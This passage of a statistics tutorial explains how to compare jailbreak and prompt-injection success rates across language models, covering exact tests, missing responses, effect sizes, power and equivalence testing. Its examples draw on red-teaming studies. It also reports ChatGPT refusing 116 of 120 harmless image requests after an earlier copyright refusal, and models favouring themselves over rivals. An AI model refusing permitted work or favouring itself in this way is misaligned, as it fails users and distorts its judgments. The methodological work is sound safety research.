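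A yes/no label has variance $p(1-p)$, so two models with the same true rate also have the same variance. The ordinary test for two rates therefore keeps its false positive rate near 5% even when the sample sizes are very unequal, provided successes aren't too rare. The same holds for the omnibus test, whose null hypothesis is that all the rates are equal.

Pairwise comparisons can still go wrong because, as noted earlier, ANOVA's pooled error term is too large for two models with rates near zero. Suppose three models have rates of 1%, 4% and 50%, with 250 independent prompts each. Their variances are 0.0099, 0.0384 and 0.25, which average 0.099. For the comparison of 1% with 4%, the pooled and separate error terms give

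$$z=\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{2\times0.099/250}}\approx1.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad z=\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{(0.0099+0.0384)/250}}\approx2.2.$$

The third model's variance hides the difference, even though that model isn't part of this comparison. The value of 2.2 is also approximate, because 1% of 250 is only two or three responses. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for 2 harmful responses against 10, and about 0.09 for 3 against 10.

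Pooling can also create false positives. If two models both have a rate of 50% and five others have rates of 1%, the pooled variance is about 0.08, less than a third of the true variance for the first two. An uncorrected test would wrongly find a difference between those two about 27% of the time. Even at Tukey's threshold for seven models, this one pair would produce a false positive about 10% of the time, double the 5% that Tukey's test allows across all 21 pairs.

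Averaging repeated responses also means that a model's ASR no longer determines the variance of its scores. In an earlier example, two models had an ASR of 50%, but one always complied with half of the prompts and the other complied with every prompt half of the time. With ten responses per prompt, their prompt averages have variances of 0.25 and 0.025. Unequal numbers of prompts would then cause the same problem as with graded scores.

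### When a model has no harmful responses

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 94 prompts that tried to override the models' instructions or safety rules. Six models had no successes, and the other four had between 29 and 67. If a model's true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

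$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 94 prompts, the upper bound is about 3.2%. It would rise to 7.5% if related prompts reduced the effective sample to 40.

The rule gives a one-sided bound. The Wilson interval mentioned earlier is two-sided, and its formula at the 95% level is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96,$$

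where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. For 0 in 94, it runs from 0% to 3.9%. The exact interval, which contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, runs from 0% to 3.8%. The two differ more at the lower end when there is a single success. For 1 in 55, Wilson gives 0.3% to 9.6% and the exact method 0.05% to 9.7%.

Fisher's exact test compares two models by taking the total number of harmful responses as fixed and calculating how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly. If one model gives no harmful responses to 94 prompts, the other must give at least six for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Four would be significant under the ordinary test for two rates, but Fisher's p-value for four is 0.12. Pairing the responses by prompt doesn't lower the threshold of six. When one model gives no harmful responses, every harmful response from the other is a discordant prompt,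 and the exact McNemar test also requires six, since $2\times(1/2)^6\approx0.03$.

With a correction for all 45 pairs of ten models, Fisher's test would require 11 successes to distinguish a model from one with none. In Jaiswal and colleagues' study, the four weaker models easily exceed that threshold, so each differs significantly from the six models with no successes. The data can't rank those six, and the study could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points between any two of them.

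### Models tested on different attacks

The study by Downey-Webb and colleagues covers three other types of attack besides the human-written prompts discussed earlier. They had $2,500 in OpenAI credits and ran into rate limits. Their main table of ASRs has six empty cells, which they attribute to limited computing and to having developed two of the attacks, optimised text and automated rewriting, against Llama-2. A second table gives the ASRs when the prompts developed against Llama-2 were sent to the other three models. The table below combines the two, with the rates from the second table in brackets.

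| Model | Human-written | Evolved prompts | Optimised text | Automated rewriting | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | – (7.5) | – (9.5) | 7.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | – | 0.5 (15.5) | – (7.5) | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – (17.0) | – (9.5) | 3.5 |

Llama-2's average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.4% covers four attacks, while GPT-3.5's 1.25% covers two. The abstract calls Llama-2 the most secure model, but the results section says that GPT-3.5 has the lowest ASR. The main table has figures for all four models on only one attack, human-written prompts, where Llama-2's ASR (1.5%) is lower than GPT-3.5's (2.0%). That difference is one prompt in 200, so it isn't evidence that Llama-2 is more robust, but the reversal does show that the published averages can't support the claim that GPT-3.5 is.

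With the bracketed rates included, every model has rates for three attacks. Weighted equally, they average 4.5% for Llama-2, 8.0% for Phi-2, 8.3% for GPT-3.5 and 10.2% for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5's rate for optimised text is 0.5% in one table and 15.5% in the other, and Downey-Webb and colleagues don't explain why. Using 0.5% would lower its average to 3.3% and make it the most robust of the four. In their breakdown by harm category, which has no gaps, Llama-2 is more robust, with an average rate of 3.0% over the six categories, compared with 7.1% for GPT-3.5.

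The labels may be a bigger problem than the gaps in the data. Downey-Webb and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against people, and agreement ranged from 20% to 100% by model and attack. Every agreement figure is a multiple of ten, so each may come from as few as ten responses. Phi-2's responses to human-written prompts were among those with 20% agreement. If that rate held for all 200 responses, people would call at least 73% of them harmful, while the judge called 7% harmful. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 both had 90% agreement on these prompts. If that rate held for all their responses, people would call between about 8% and 12% of each model's responses harmful, which is too narrow a range to rank the two models.

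### Filling or avoiding the gaps

The safest way to handle empty cells is to compare models only on the attacks, and preferably the prompts, that they all received. Suppose Niloy and Rahaman had been unable to run hypothetical framing on Llama-3.2-3B. Its ASR on the other four attacks would average 18.0%, the second-lowest of the seven models, although its full ASR of 30.8% is the second-highest. Dropping hypothetical framing for every model would be fairer, but it would discard the attack on which the models differ most.

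Estimated marginal means can fill a missing cell with a regression prediction, but only by assuming that the cell follows the pattern of the others. For Llama-3.2-3B under hypothetical framing, an additive model in percentage points would predict a rate of 43% if that cell were missing, whereas the measured rate was 82%. Using the predicted rate would make the model's overall ASR 23% and rank it fourth instead of second. The prediction is too low because it omits the interaction between model and attack, which a regression cannot estimate for an untested combination. The assumption is especially doubtful for the study by Downey-Webb and colleagues, because they developed two of the attacks against one of the models.

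When every cell has data but the cells differ in size, the researcher has to choose how to weight them. This happens, for example, if model A answered mostly direct requests and model B answered a more even mix.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 in 240 (10%) | 3 in 60 (5%) | 5 |
| Hypothetical | 36 in 60 (60%) | 18 in 40 (45%) | 15 |
| All responses | 60 in 300 (20%) | 21 in 100 (21%) | −1 |

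Model A is easier to jailbreak under both attacks, yet its overall ASR is lower. ANOVA software offers several types of sums of squares, which compare A and B in different ways. Type I adds terms in the order the researcher lists them, so listing the model first means testing the misleading overall difference of −1 point.

Type II compares the models within each attack and assumes that the true difference is the same under both. It weights each difference by $n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)$, which is 48 for direct requests and 24 for hypothetical framing. The result is

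$$\frac{48\times5+24\times15}{48+24}\approx8.3\text{ points}.$$

Type III includes the interaction and gives every attack equal weight, so its difference is 10 points. The standard errors calculated from the separate cells are 4.1 points for Type II and 5.3 for Type III, with p-values of about 0.04 and 0.06. Type II is more precise because it gives more weight to the attack with more data. But if the difference varies by attack, the Type II result depends partly on how many prompts the researcher ran for each attack. Type III suits a claim about an equal mix of attacks.

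All three types give the same result when every combination of model and attack has the same number of responses. Type III has no clear meaning when a cell is empty, because its equal-weight average would include an unobserved rate. In the statistical software R, the Type III result also depends on how the researcher codes the factors. With the default coding and an interaction, the test for the language model compares the models only under the first attack listed. Mandujano Reyes uses Type III to test a mixed model whose only fixed effect is the language model, so Type II would give the same answer.

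### Responses that never arrived

Jaiswal and colleagues also ran 73 jailbreak prompts on six models and lost many responses to timeouts. The table shows how the rates depend on the treatment of missing labels. The last column gives the range of possible rates, with the low end assuming that every missing response was harmless and the high end that every one was harmful.

| Model | Harmful | Harmless | No label | Share of all 73 | Share of labelled | Possible range |
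|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 49 | 4 | 20 | 67% | 92% | 67–95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36 | 16 | 21 | 49% | 69% | 49–78% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 47 | 18 | 11% | 15% | 11–36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 35 | 31 | 10% | 17% | 10–52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 1 | 54 | 18 | 1% | 2% | 1–26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 73 | 0% | none | 0–100% |

Jaiswal and colleagues count timeouts as safe when they report 67% for Gemma3-1B. Changing the denominator reverses the order of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. On these 73 prompts, Gemma3-1B must be weaker than Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, whatever the missing responses contained. Its comparison with Llama-3.2-3B is less certain, and Qwen3-4B can't be ranked at all.

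Discarding failed responses leaves the rate unbiased only if harmful and harmless responses are equally likely to survive. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, and let $r_H$ and $r_S$ be the chances that a harmful and a harmless response reach the judge. The odds of harm among the labelled responses are then

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{r_H}{r_S}.$$

Timeouts may well break this condition, because a detailed, compliant answer takes longer to generate than a short refusal. Suppose a model's true jailbreak rate is 30%, and 60% of its harmful responses finish in time but 95% of its harmless ones do. Its rate among completed responses is about 21%, so a second model with the same true rate and no timeouts would appear about nine points easier to jailbreak. Counting the timeouts as safe would widen the gap to 12 points.

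Repeating the failed requests with a longer time limit is better than either treatment. If that is impossible, reporting the number of missing responses for each model lets readers calculate the possible range.

Some missing responses are outcomes that should be scored. If a provider's filter blocks a response, the user doesn't receive it, so it should count as harmless when measuring the safety of the whole service. If 100 of 250 responses are blocked and 30 of the other 150 are harmful, the service's attack success rate is 12%. Discarding the blocked responses would raise it to 20%.

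Empty responses are harder to classify. Phi-3 and Mistral-7B, two of the six models with no successes in 94 prompts, often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues counted this as safe behaviour and suggested that an internal safety mechanism had blocked the output, but they didn't test this. A technical fault could also produce empty responses. Mistral-7B complied with 62% of prompts in Niloy and Rahaman's study, which is a reason to doubt the safety explanation, although the two studies used different prompts and judges. If half of the 94 responses were faults, the rule of three would apply to the other 47, and the upper bound would double to 6.4%.

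## Which effect size to report and how small a difference can be detected

A p-value doesn't show how much two models differ, because it depends on both the size of the difference and the number of prompts. Scores of 20% and 21% give an unpaired p-value of about 0.0001 with 50,000 prompts per model, while scores of 20% and 40% give 0.17 with 20 prompts per model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials and didn't rely on testing for a difference from chance. With that many trials, an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant.

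An effect size measures how large a difference is. Researchers can choose from many such measures, and the difference between the same two ASRs can look alarming or trivial depending on the measure they choose.

### Cohen's d for yes/no labels

Niloy and Rahaman chose Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by their pooled standard deviation. With equal sample sizes,

$$d=\frac{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{2}}.$$

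Mistral-7B's ASR is 62.0% and Llama-3.2-3B's is 30.8%. Their labels have variances of 0.236 and 0.213, so $s$ is 0.474 and $d=0.312/0.474\approx0.66$.

Cohen's d adds no information to the two ASRs. It divides their difference by a standard deviation, which for yes/no labels is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and so follows from the rate. This divisor shrinks as the rates approach 0% or 100%. For data such as heights, the standard deviation does add information, because the averages alone don't show how much people vary.

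The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as rough conventions for behavioural research. By that standard, the difference between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B is medium to large. But the cut-offs don't reflect how much damage a harmful response does or how many requests a model receives, so they can't show whether a difference in safety matters.

Paired studies often report a different quantity, $d_z$, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences. When both models' labels have the same variance and their correlation is $r$,

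$$d_z=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

$d$ and $d_z$ are equal when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, $d_z$ is more than twice $d$, even though neither model's ASR has changed. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the totals for each attack family imply that both models failed on between 54 and 77 of the same prompts, which puts $d_z$ between 0.49 and 0.67. $d_z$ is useful for planning a paired study, because the paired t statistic is $d_z\sqrt n$, but it is a poor way to compare results across studies. A paper that reports "Cohen's d" for paired data should specify which version it used.

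### Differences, ratios and Cohen's h

The simplest alternative is the risk difference, which is one ASR minus the other. The risk ratio divides one ASR by the other, and the odds ratio does the same with the odds. Cohen's h is the difference between the two rates after an arcsine transformation:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}.$$

| ASRs compared | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's d | Cohen's h |
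|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.0% and 30.8% | 31.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 3% and 1% | 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 57% and 50% | 7 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The first row shows the real pair. If we ignore the pairing, its 95% intervals are 23 to 40 points for the risk difference, 1.6 to 2.5 for the risk ratio and 2.5 to 5.3 for the odds ratio. With the standard errors given in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the intervals are 0.48 to 0.84 for d and 0.46 to 0.81 for h.

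An odds ratio of 3.7 is easy to misread as "3.7 times as likely", when harmful responses were only twice as common. The odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree when both rates are low, as in the second row. The risk ratio, however, depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If harmful responses rise from 1% to 3%, their risk ratio is 3, but the risk ratio for harmless responses, which fall from 99% to 97%, is 0.98. The odds ratio for harmless responses is the inverse of the one for harmful responses.

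By Cohen's conventions, the differences in the last two rows are both below "small", but they differ in a way that neither d nor h reflects. On a million harmful requests, the model at 3% would give three times as many harmful responses as the model at 1%, which is 20,000 more. The model at 57% would give 70,000 more than the model at 50%, a larger absolute difference but a much smaller relative one.

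Cohen's h measures how easy a difference between two rates is to detect. The arcsine transformation gives every rate approximately the same standard error, so pairs of rates with the same h need about the same number of prompts to tell apart. This makes h useful for planning a study, but a difference that is hard to detect can still be serious.

Publishing the rates beside h also lets readers check it. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests after refusing a copyright-related request earlier in the same conversation, but none of 40 in fresh conversations. The paper gives an h of 2.91, but the formula gives 2.77. Both values are close to the maximum of 3.14, and the two refusal rates show how large the difference is without h.

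### Is there a good case for Cohen's d?

The best argument for d is that it has no units. If one study grades harm from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 2, a researcher can't average their raw differences but can average their d values, as meta-analyses in psychology and medicine routinely do.

The argument is weaker when the outcome is yes/no, since rates are already comparable across studies. Combining yes/no outcomes with continuous ones is also difficult. Meta-analysts often convert an odds ratio to d by multiplying its logarithm by $\sqrt3/\pi$, or about 0.55, which assumes that a continuous scale underlies the yes/no label. For 3% against 1%, this conversion gives 0.62, while calculating d directly gives 0.14. For 57% against 50%, the two methods give 0.16 and 0.14. A meta-analysis that mixed d values from the two methods could therefore show differences caused by the methods rather than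 the models.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour themselves and their developers over rivals. They gave three reasons for using d even though their data were often skewed and had unequal variances: scientists widely understand it, large samples deal with the non-normality, and equal group sizes deal with the unequal variances. The second and third reasons support the significance tests, but they don't make d easier to interpret when the standard deviation is tiny. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that skewed data make d harder to interpret.

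Their own results show how extreme the problem can be. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o that it was a rival model and measured how often it matched words such as "me" and "mine" with the name GPT. When told it was Gemini, it did so 5.8% of the time on average, and d (measured from an even split) was −2.0. When told it was Claude, the average was 0.1% and d was −46.6. The averages differ by less than six points, and d changed so much mainly because the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.011. Counting whole runs gives a more sensible comparison. GPT-4o mostly adopted the false identity in 227 of 240 runs when told it was Gemini and in all 240 when told it was Claude.

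A small difference can also have a large effect size if the standard deviation is small. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software at 5.74 out of 7 when the software used GPT and 5.62 when it used Gemini, which gave a d of 0.74. For a medical chatbot, the ratings were 4.61 with GPT and 4.36 with Claude, and d was 0.63. The second difference is about twice as large in points but has a smaller d.

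Lehr and colleagues reply that models use only a narrow part of such scales, so a small shift can decide which option ranks first. They added the common language effect size, the chance that a random rating of one option beats a random rating of the other, with ties counted as half. It was 69% for the security software and 66% for the chatbot. This defence is fair for ratings that people use to choose between options, but it doesn't apply well to harm grades, because a response that is 0.1 grades worse does little extra damage, however consistently a model produces it.

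The unit of analysis can also inflate d. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score rose from 0.525 to 0.866 when the prompt included examples. That d implies a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the scores are shares of correct answers, individual answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 and d would be 0.80, so the published d must be based on the spread of averages over many answers. The paper advises against taking 10.98 as a precise measure and attributes it partly to near-zero variance.

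For jailbreak rates, d is therefore a weak choice. The two ASRs and their difference, with a confidence interval, are enough for most practical questions, and the risk ratio is also useful when the rates are low.

### Effect sizes for grades and for several models

With graded scores, the standard deviation carries real information and d makes more sense. Hedges' g corrects a slight upward bias in small samples:

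$$g\approx d\left(1-\frac{3}{4N-9}\right),$$

where $N$ is the total number of scores for both models. The correction is about 4% for ten scores per model and 0.15% for 250.

Cliff's delta uses only the order of the grades. It is the chance that a random response from model A gets a higher grade than one from model B, minus the chance that it gets a lower grade. For yes/no labels, it equals the risk difference, just as the Mann-Whitney test reduces to a comparison of two rates.

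Cliff's delta ranges from −1 to 1, so it avoids the extreme values that Cohen's d can take, but once two sets of grades no longer overlap, it stays the same however far apart they are. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports both measures for the effect of a personality prompt on how models communicate. Cohen's d was −12.4 for GPT-4o and −6.9 for Grok-3, while Cliff's delta was −1 for both.

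In milder cases, the two kinds of measure usually rank effects in the same order. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which measured how models change the style of personal stories, d and a rank-based measure correlated above 0.98 across the stylistic features. The choice of measure therefore rarely affects which effect is largest, but this agreement doesn't make Cohen's labels any more meaningful.

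An omnibus test needs an effect size that covers all the models. Eta squared, the share of variance between models, is about 0.10 for the seven-model data but only 0.016 without Mistral-7B, so it depends heavily on which models the researcher included. It is also too high in small samples. In Contreras's comparison of 20 models with ten scores each, it is 0.15, although no pair of models differed significantly in Tukey's test. Omega squared, which corrects for this bias, is 0.06 for that study and still 0.10 for the seven models.

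Kendall's W is a similar effect size for the Friedman test and Cochran's Q. With $n$ prompts and $k$ models, W is the test statistic divided by $n(k-1)$. It is 0 when the models' average ranks are all equal and 1 when the models rank in the same order on every prompt. W is at least 0.14 for the seven-model data, but only 0.003 for the six models that Mandujano Reyes compared on 1,497 questions. The repeated-measures test on those six gave p = 0.0005, so the models do differ, but the results on a single question give almost no information about which is better.

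### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they can calculate how many prompts this requires from the standard error.

Suppose the true difference is $\delta$. An uncorrected test at the 0.05 level finds a difference significant when the observed value exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed values vary around $\delta$, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So $\delta$ must be at least $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. If $V$ is the variance that one prompt contributes to the difference, the standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$, and

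$$n=\frac{2.80^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

In an unpaired comparison, $V$ is the sum of the two models' variances. For rates of 1% and 3%, this is $0.0099+0.0291=0.039$, so $n=7.85\times0.039/0.02^2\approx770$ prompts per model. In a paired comparison, $V$ is that sum minus twice the covariance. With a correlation of 0.5, $V$ falls to 0.022 and $n$ to about 430. For 21 pairs of models, the Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.04, which nearly doubles the required $n$ in both cases.

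| ASRs to distinguish | Unpaired | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Unpaired, 21 comparisons | Paired, 21 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 430 | 1,470 | 830 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 550 | 2,090 | 1,050 |

The figures for the low rates are optimistic. With 770 prompts, one model would produce about eight harmful responses and the other 23, and Fisher's exact test would need roughly 865 prompts per model. A correlation of 0.5 is also close to the highest possible for rates of 1% and 3%, since the weaker model would have to fail on nearly 90% of the prompts on which the safer one fails. If the prompts are variants of a smaller number of base requests, all the required numbers of prompts must be multiplied by the design effect.

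Solving the formula for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable difference. With 250 prompts per model and an ASR of 20% for one of the two models, it is 10.8 points for a single unpaired test, 7.5 points if the test is paired and the correlation is 0.5, and about 15 points for an unpaired test with Bonferroni's correction. Of the 15 pairwise differences among the six stronger models in the seven-model study, seven are smaller than 7.5 points and all are smaller than 15.

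Collecting more responses per prompt can also make smaller differences detectable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which this reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. When two models' labels are related in more complicated ways, simulation is easier than a formula. The evalci library that Chandrahas describes supports both methods.

### What low power does to published results

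Low power makes researchers miss some differences and overestimate the ones they find. Suppose the true ASRs of Gemma2-9B and Phi-4-14B were 26% and 20%, as observed. An unpaired test with 250 prompts per model would detect this difference only 36% of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 7.4 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true difference of six points. These results would average about ten points.

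Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned that underpowered comparisons were widespread in language research. They estimated the smallest improvement that each test in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, could detect with 80% power. For MRPC, which has 1,725 items, it was 1.62 points, while the average reported improvement was 0.63. The average reported improvement was also below the detectable minimum on two other GLUE tests. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power, and that about half would have been significant if tested. These estimates rely on predicting how often two models agree, because most papers hadn't published the individual answers.

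Safety researchers have since reported power for their own studies, and the detectable differences are often large:

- Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable change would take four times as many requests.
- *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often AI agents leak private information, gives a minimum of 11.7 points with 117 cases per group and 17.2 points with 50. Rates near 50% are harder to distinguish, and 117 cases would then detect only about 18 points.
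- *Mind the GAP* (2026), which compares models' refusals in text with what they do when they have tools, gives 10 to 13 points for about 252 responses per model and condition. If those figures are for a single test, its correction for 18 comparisons would raise them to about 14 to 18 points. Its main effects were 21 to 57 points, so the study could still detect them.

Detecting a difference between models takes far more data when the harm is rare. Kaur estimated that eight safety test suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For 80% power, the formula above gives about 4,670 prompts per model.

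The 80% power target is a convention. A test with 80% power misses a real difference one time in five, which may be too often if the difference means a model has become less safe. Kaplan notes that raising power from 80% to 95% increases the minimum detectable change by a factor of 1.29, so detecting the same difference requires about 1.65 times as many prompts.

Researchers should calculate power before the study, based on a difference they would care about. *Capable but Careless* also calculates it afterwards from the differences it observed, and gets more than 99.7% for each main comparison. Card and colleagues advise against this. A large observed difference always produces high power, so the result only restates the p-value.

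### Showing that two models are equally safe

Under the content judge, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have ASRs of 17.2% and 18.4%, which don't differ significantly. But a high p-value doesn't show that two models are equally robust. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

In Kaplan's study, an unmodified model complied with 13% of the harmful requests, and a version fine-tuned on correct medical advice complied with 21%. With only 35 requests, that difference is not statistically significant, but a reader who took this to mean that the two models were equally safe could overlook a relative increase of more than half in harmful responses.

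In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\Delta$ in either direction, so the researcher needs evidence to claim equivalence. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction, each at the 0.05 level. The researcher claims equivalence only if both tests are significant. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

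For the two Llama models, the difference is 1.2 points with an unpaired standard error of 3.4, so the 90% interval runs from −4.4 to 6.8. Because the upper end exceeds five points, the test does not show equivalence within a five-point margin. If both models had a true ASR of 18%, an unpaired study would need about 1,010 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, and about 6,320 per model for two points.

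A single one-sided test is enough if only one direction matters, for example when a developer wants to show that an update is no less safe than its predecessor. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this a non-inferiority claim and advises setting the margin before the experiment, based on a practical requirement rather than a round number.

A difference can be statistically significant but small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safety scores change when software around a model lets it plan and use tools. One such set-up, ReAct, had a significant effect (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction) that was within the equivalence margin of two points. The researchers considered two points the smallest difference that could affect a deployment decision. On individual benchmarks, they found equivalence in only four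 of 12 comparisons.

The equivalence margin is the hardest part to justify. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs of its eight best models for equivalence within five points, and justified that margin by the 30 to 48 points separating them from the next group. That may be reasonable for choosing among models on answer quality. In a jailbreak study, the difference between 1% and 6% would still matter even if the comparison included a very weak model such as Mistral-7B.

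Kaplan and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* both avoid choosing a margin and instead report the smallest one that the data would support. For the two Llama models, that margin would be 6.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger differences without establishing that smaller ones are harmless. It treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any margin that researchers could defend.

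*Safety Under Scaffolding* also notes that a fixed margin in percentage points means different things at different rates. A two-point margin is modest for a model with an ASR of 30%, but for a model at 1% it would allow harmful responses to almost triple. A margin on the risk ratio avoids this problem but requires much more data. If two models both had a true rate of 1%, it would take about 10,300 independent prompts per model to show with 80% power that neither model's rate is more than 1.5 times the other's.

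## Whether the result holds for other prompts, attacks and training runs

Adding prompts makes a comparison more precise, but only for claims about prompts. The p-value doesn't show whether the more robust model would also do better against a new attack unless the standard error includes the variation between attacks. To support a claim that the model's developer has a safer way of training models, the standard error would have to include the variation between training runs.

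### One difference and four claims

The standard error of a difference depends on what a repetition of the study would keep the same. The table shows this for the 10.8-point difference between Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B, again assuming that both models failed on 42 of the same prompts.

| The claim covers | What a repetition would change | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
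| These 250 prompts | responses | 1.6 | 8 to 14 |
| Other prompts from the same five attack families | responses and prompts | 2.2 | 6 to 15 |
| Other attack families | responses, prompts and families | 10.0 | −17 to 38 |
| Other models trained the same two ways, same five families | responses, prompts and training runs | 5.3 | 0 to 21 |

Two of these figures depend on outside assumptions. Niloy and Rahaman collected one response per prompt, so the randomness of generation can't be separated from the differences between prompts in their data. The 1.6 is based on the assumption that each of these sources accounts for half of the variance within families. The 5.3 is based on an estimate of how much retraining changes a model's score, taken from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which studied much smaller models.

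The right standard error depends on the claim. A company choosing between the two released models can ignore variation between training runs, because it will use these models and not retrained copies. A regulator with a fixed list of forbidden requests may care only about the prompts on that list. But most papers describe their result as a difference in robustness, and that claim covers at least other prompts of the same kind.

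### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish between fixed and new test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They define benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy as its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained.

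Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes testing as two draws: the choice of question fixes $p_i$, and the model then generates $k$ responses to it. The average over $n$ questions estimates both kinds of accuracy, but with different variances:

$$\text{benchmark: }\frac{1}{n^2k}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \text{generalised: }\frac1n\left[\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{k}\right].$$

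The benchmark variance contains only the response noise described earlier. The generalised variance adds the prompt noise, $\mathrm{Var}(p)/n$.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares three ways of calculating confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt n$. Its intervals are valid for generalised accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between questions as noise even when the questions are fixed. Averaging several trials per question, without a regression, gives narrower intervals for both. A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a class that includes the logistic mixed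 model, gives the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, and its point estimates are similar to those from the other methods. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tested mixed models on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. The models could again estimate generalised accuracy correctly, and with less uncertainty than methods without a regression. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims it only for a well-specified model.

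Mixed models also provide information that an average can't. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical validity. Their results varied less between trials on the table task, and less between questions on the validity task. Repeating the same table questions would therefore change the score relatively little, but writing new ones could change it more. On GPQA-Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. If the same is true of harmful prompts, a researcher can't rely on experts' impressions to balance a prompt set.

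All three benchmarks measure capability, and safety prompts differ from their questions in two relevant ways. Many language models refuse some safety prompts every time, which makes a mixed model's estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. Developers also train language models to refuse particular published prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models* removed some test prompts because they also appeared in its safety training data. A language model may do well on such prompts and badly on new ones, and a mixed model fitted to the published prompts would not reveal this difference.

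*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models to results that include SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, with a random intercept for each prompt. As with variants of a base request, a claim about new prompts also needs a random effect that lets the differences between conditions vary from prompt to prompt.

### Fixed or random prompts

The argument for treating test items as random comes from the psychology of language. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised researchers who tested people on a list of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their significance tests accounted for variation between people but not between words, so the results might have held only for the words they used.

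Clark's remedy combines two tests. $F_1$ treats the people as a random sample, $F_2$ does the same for the words, and

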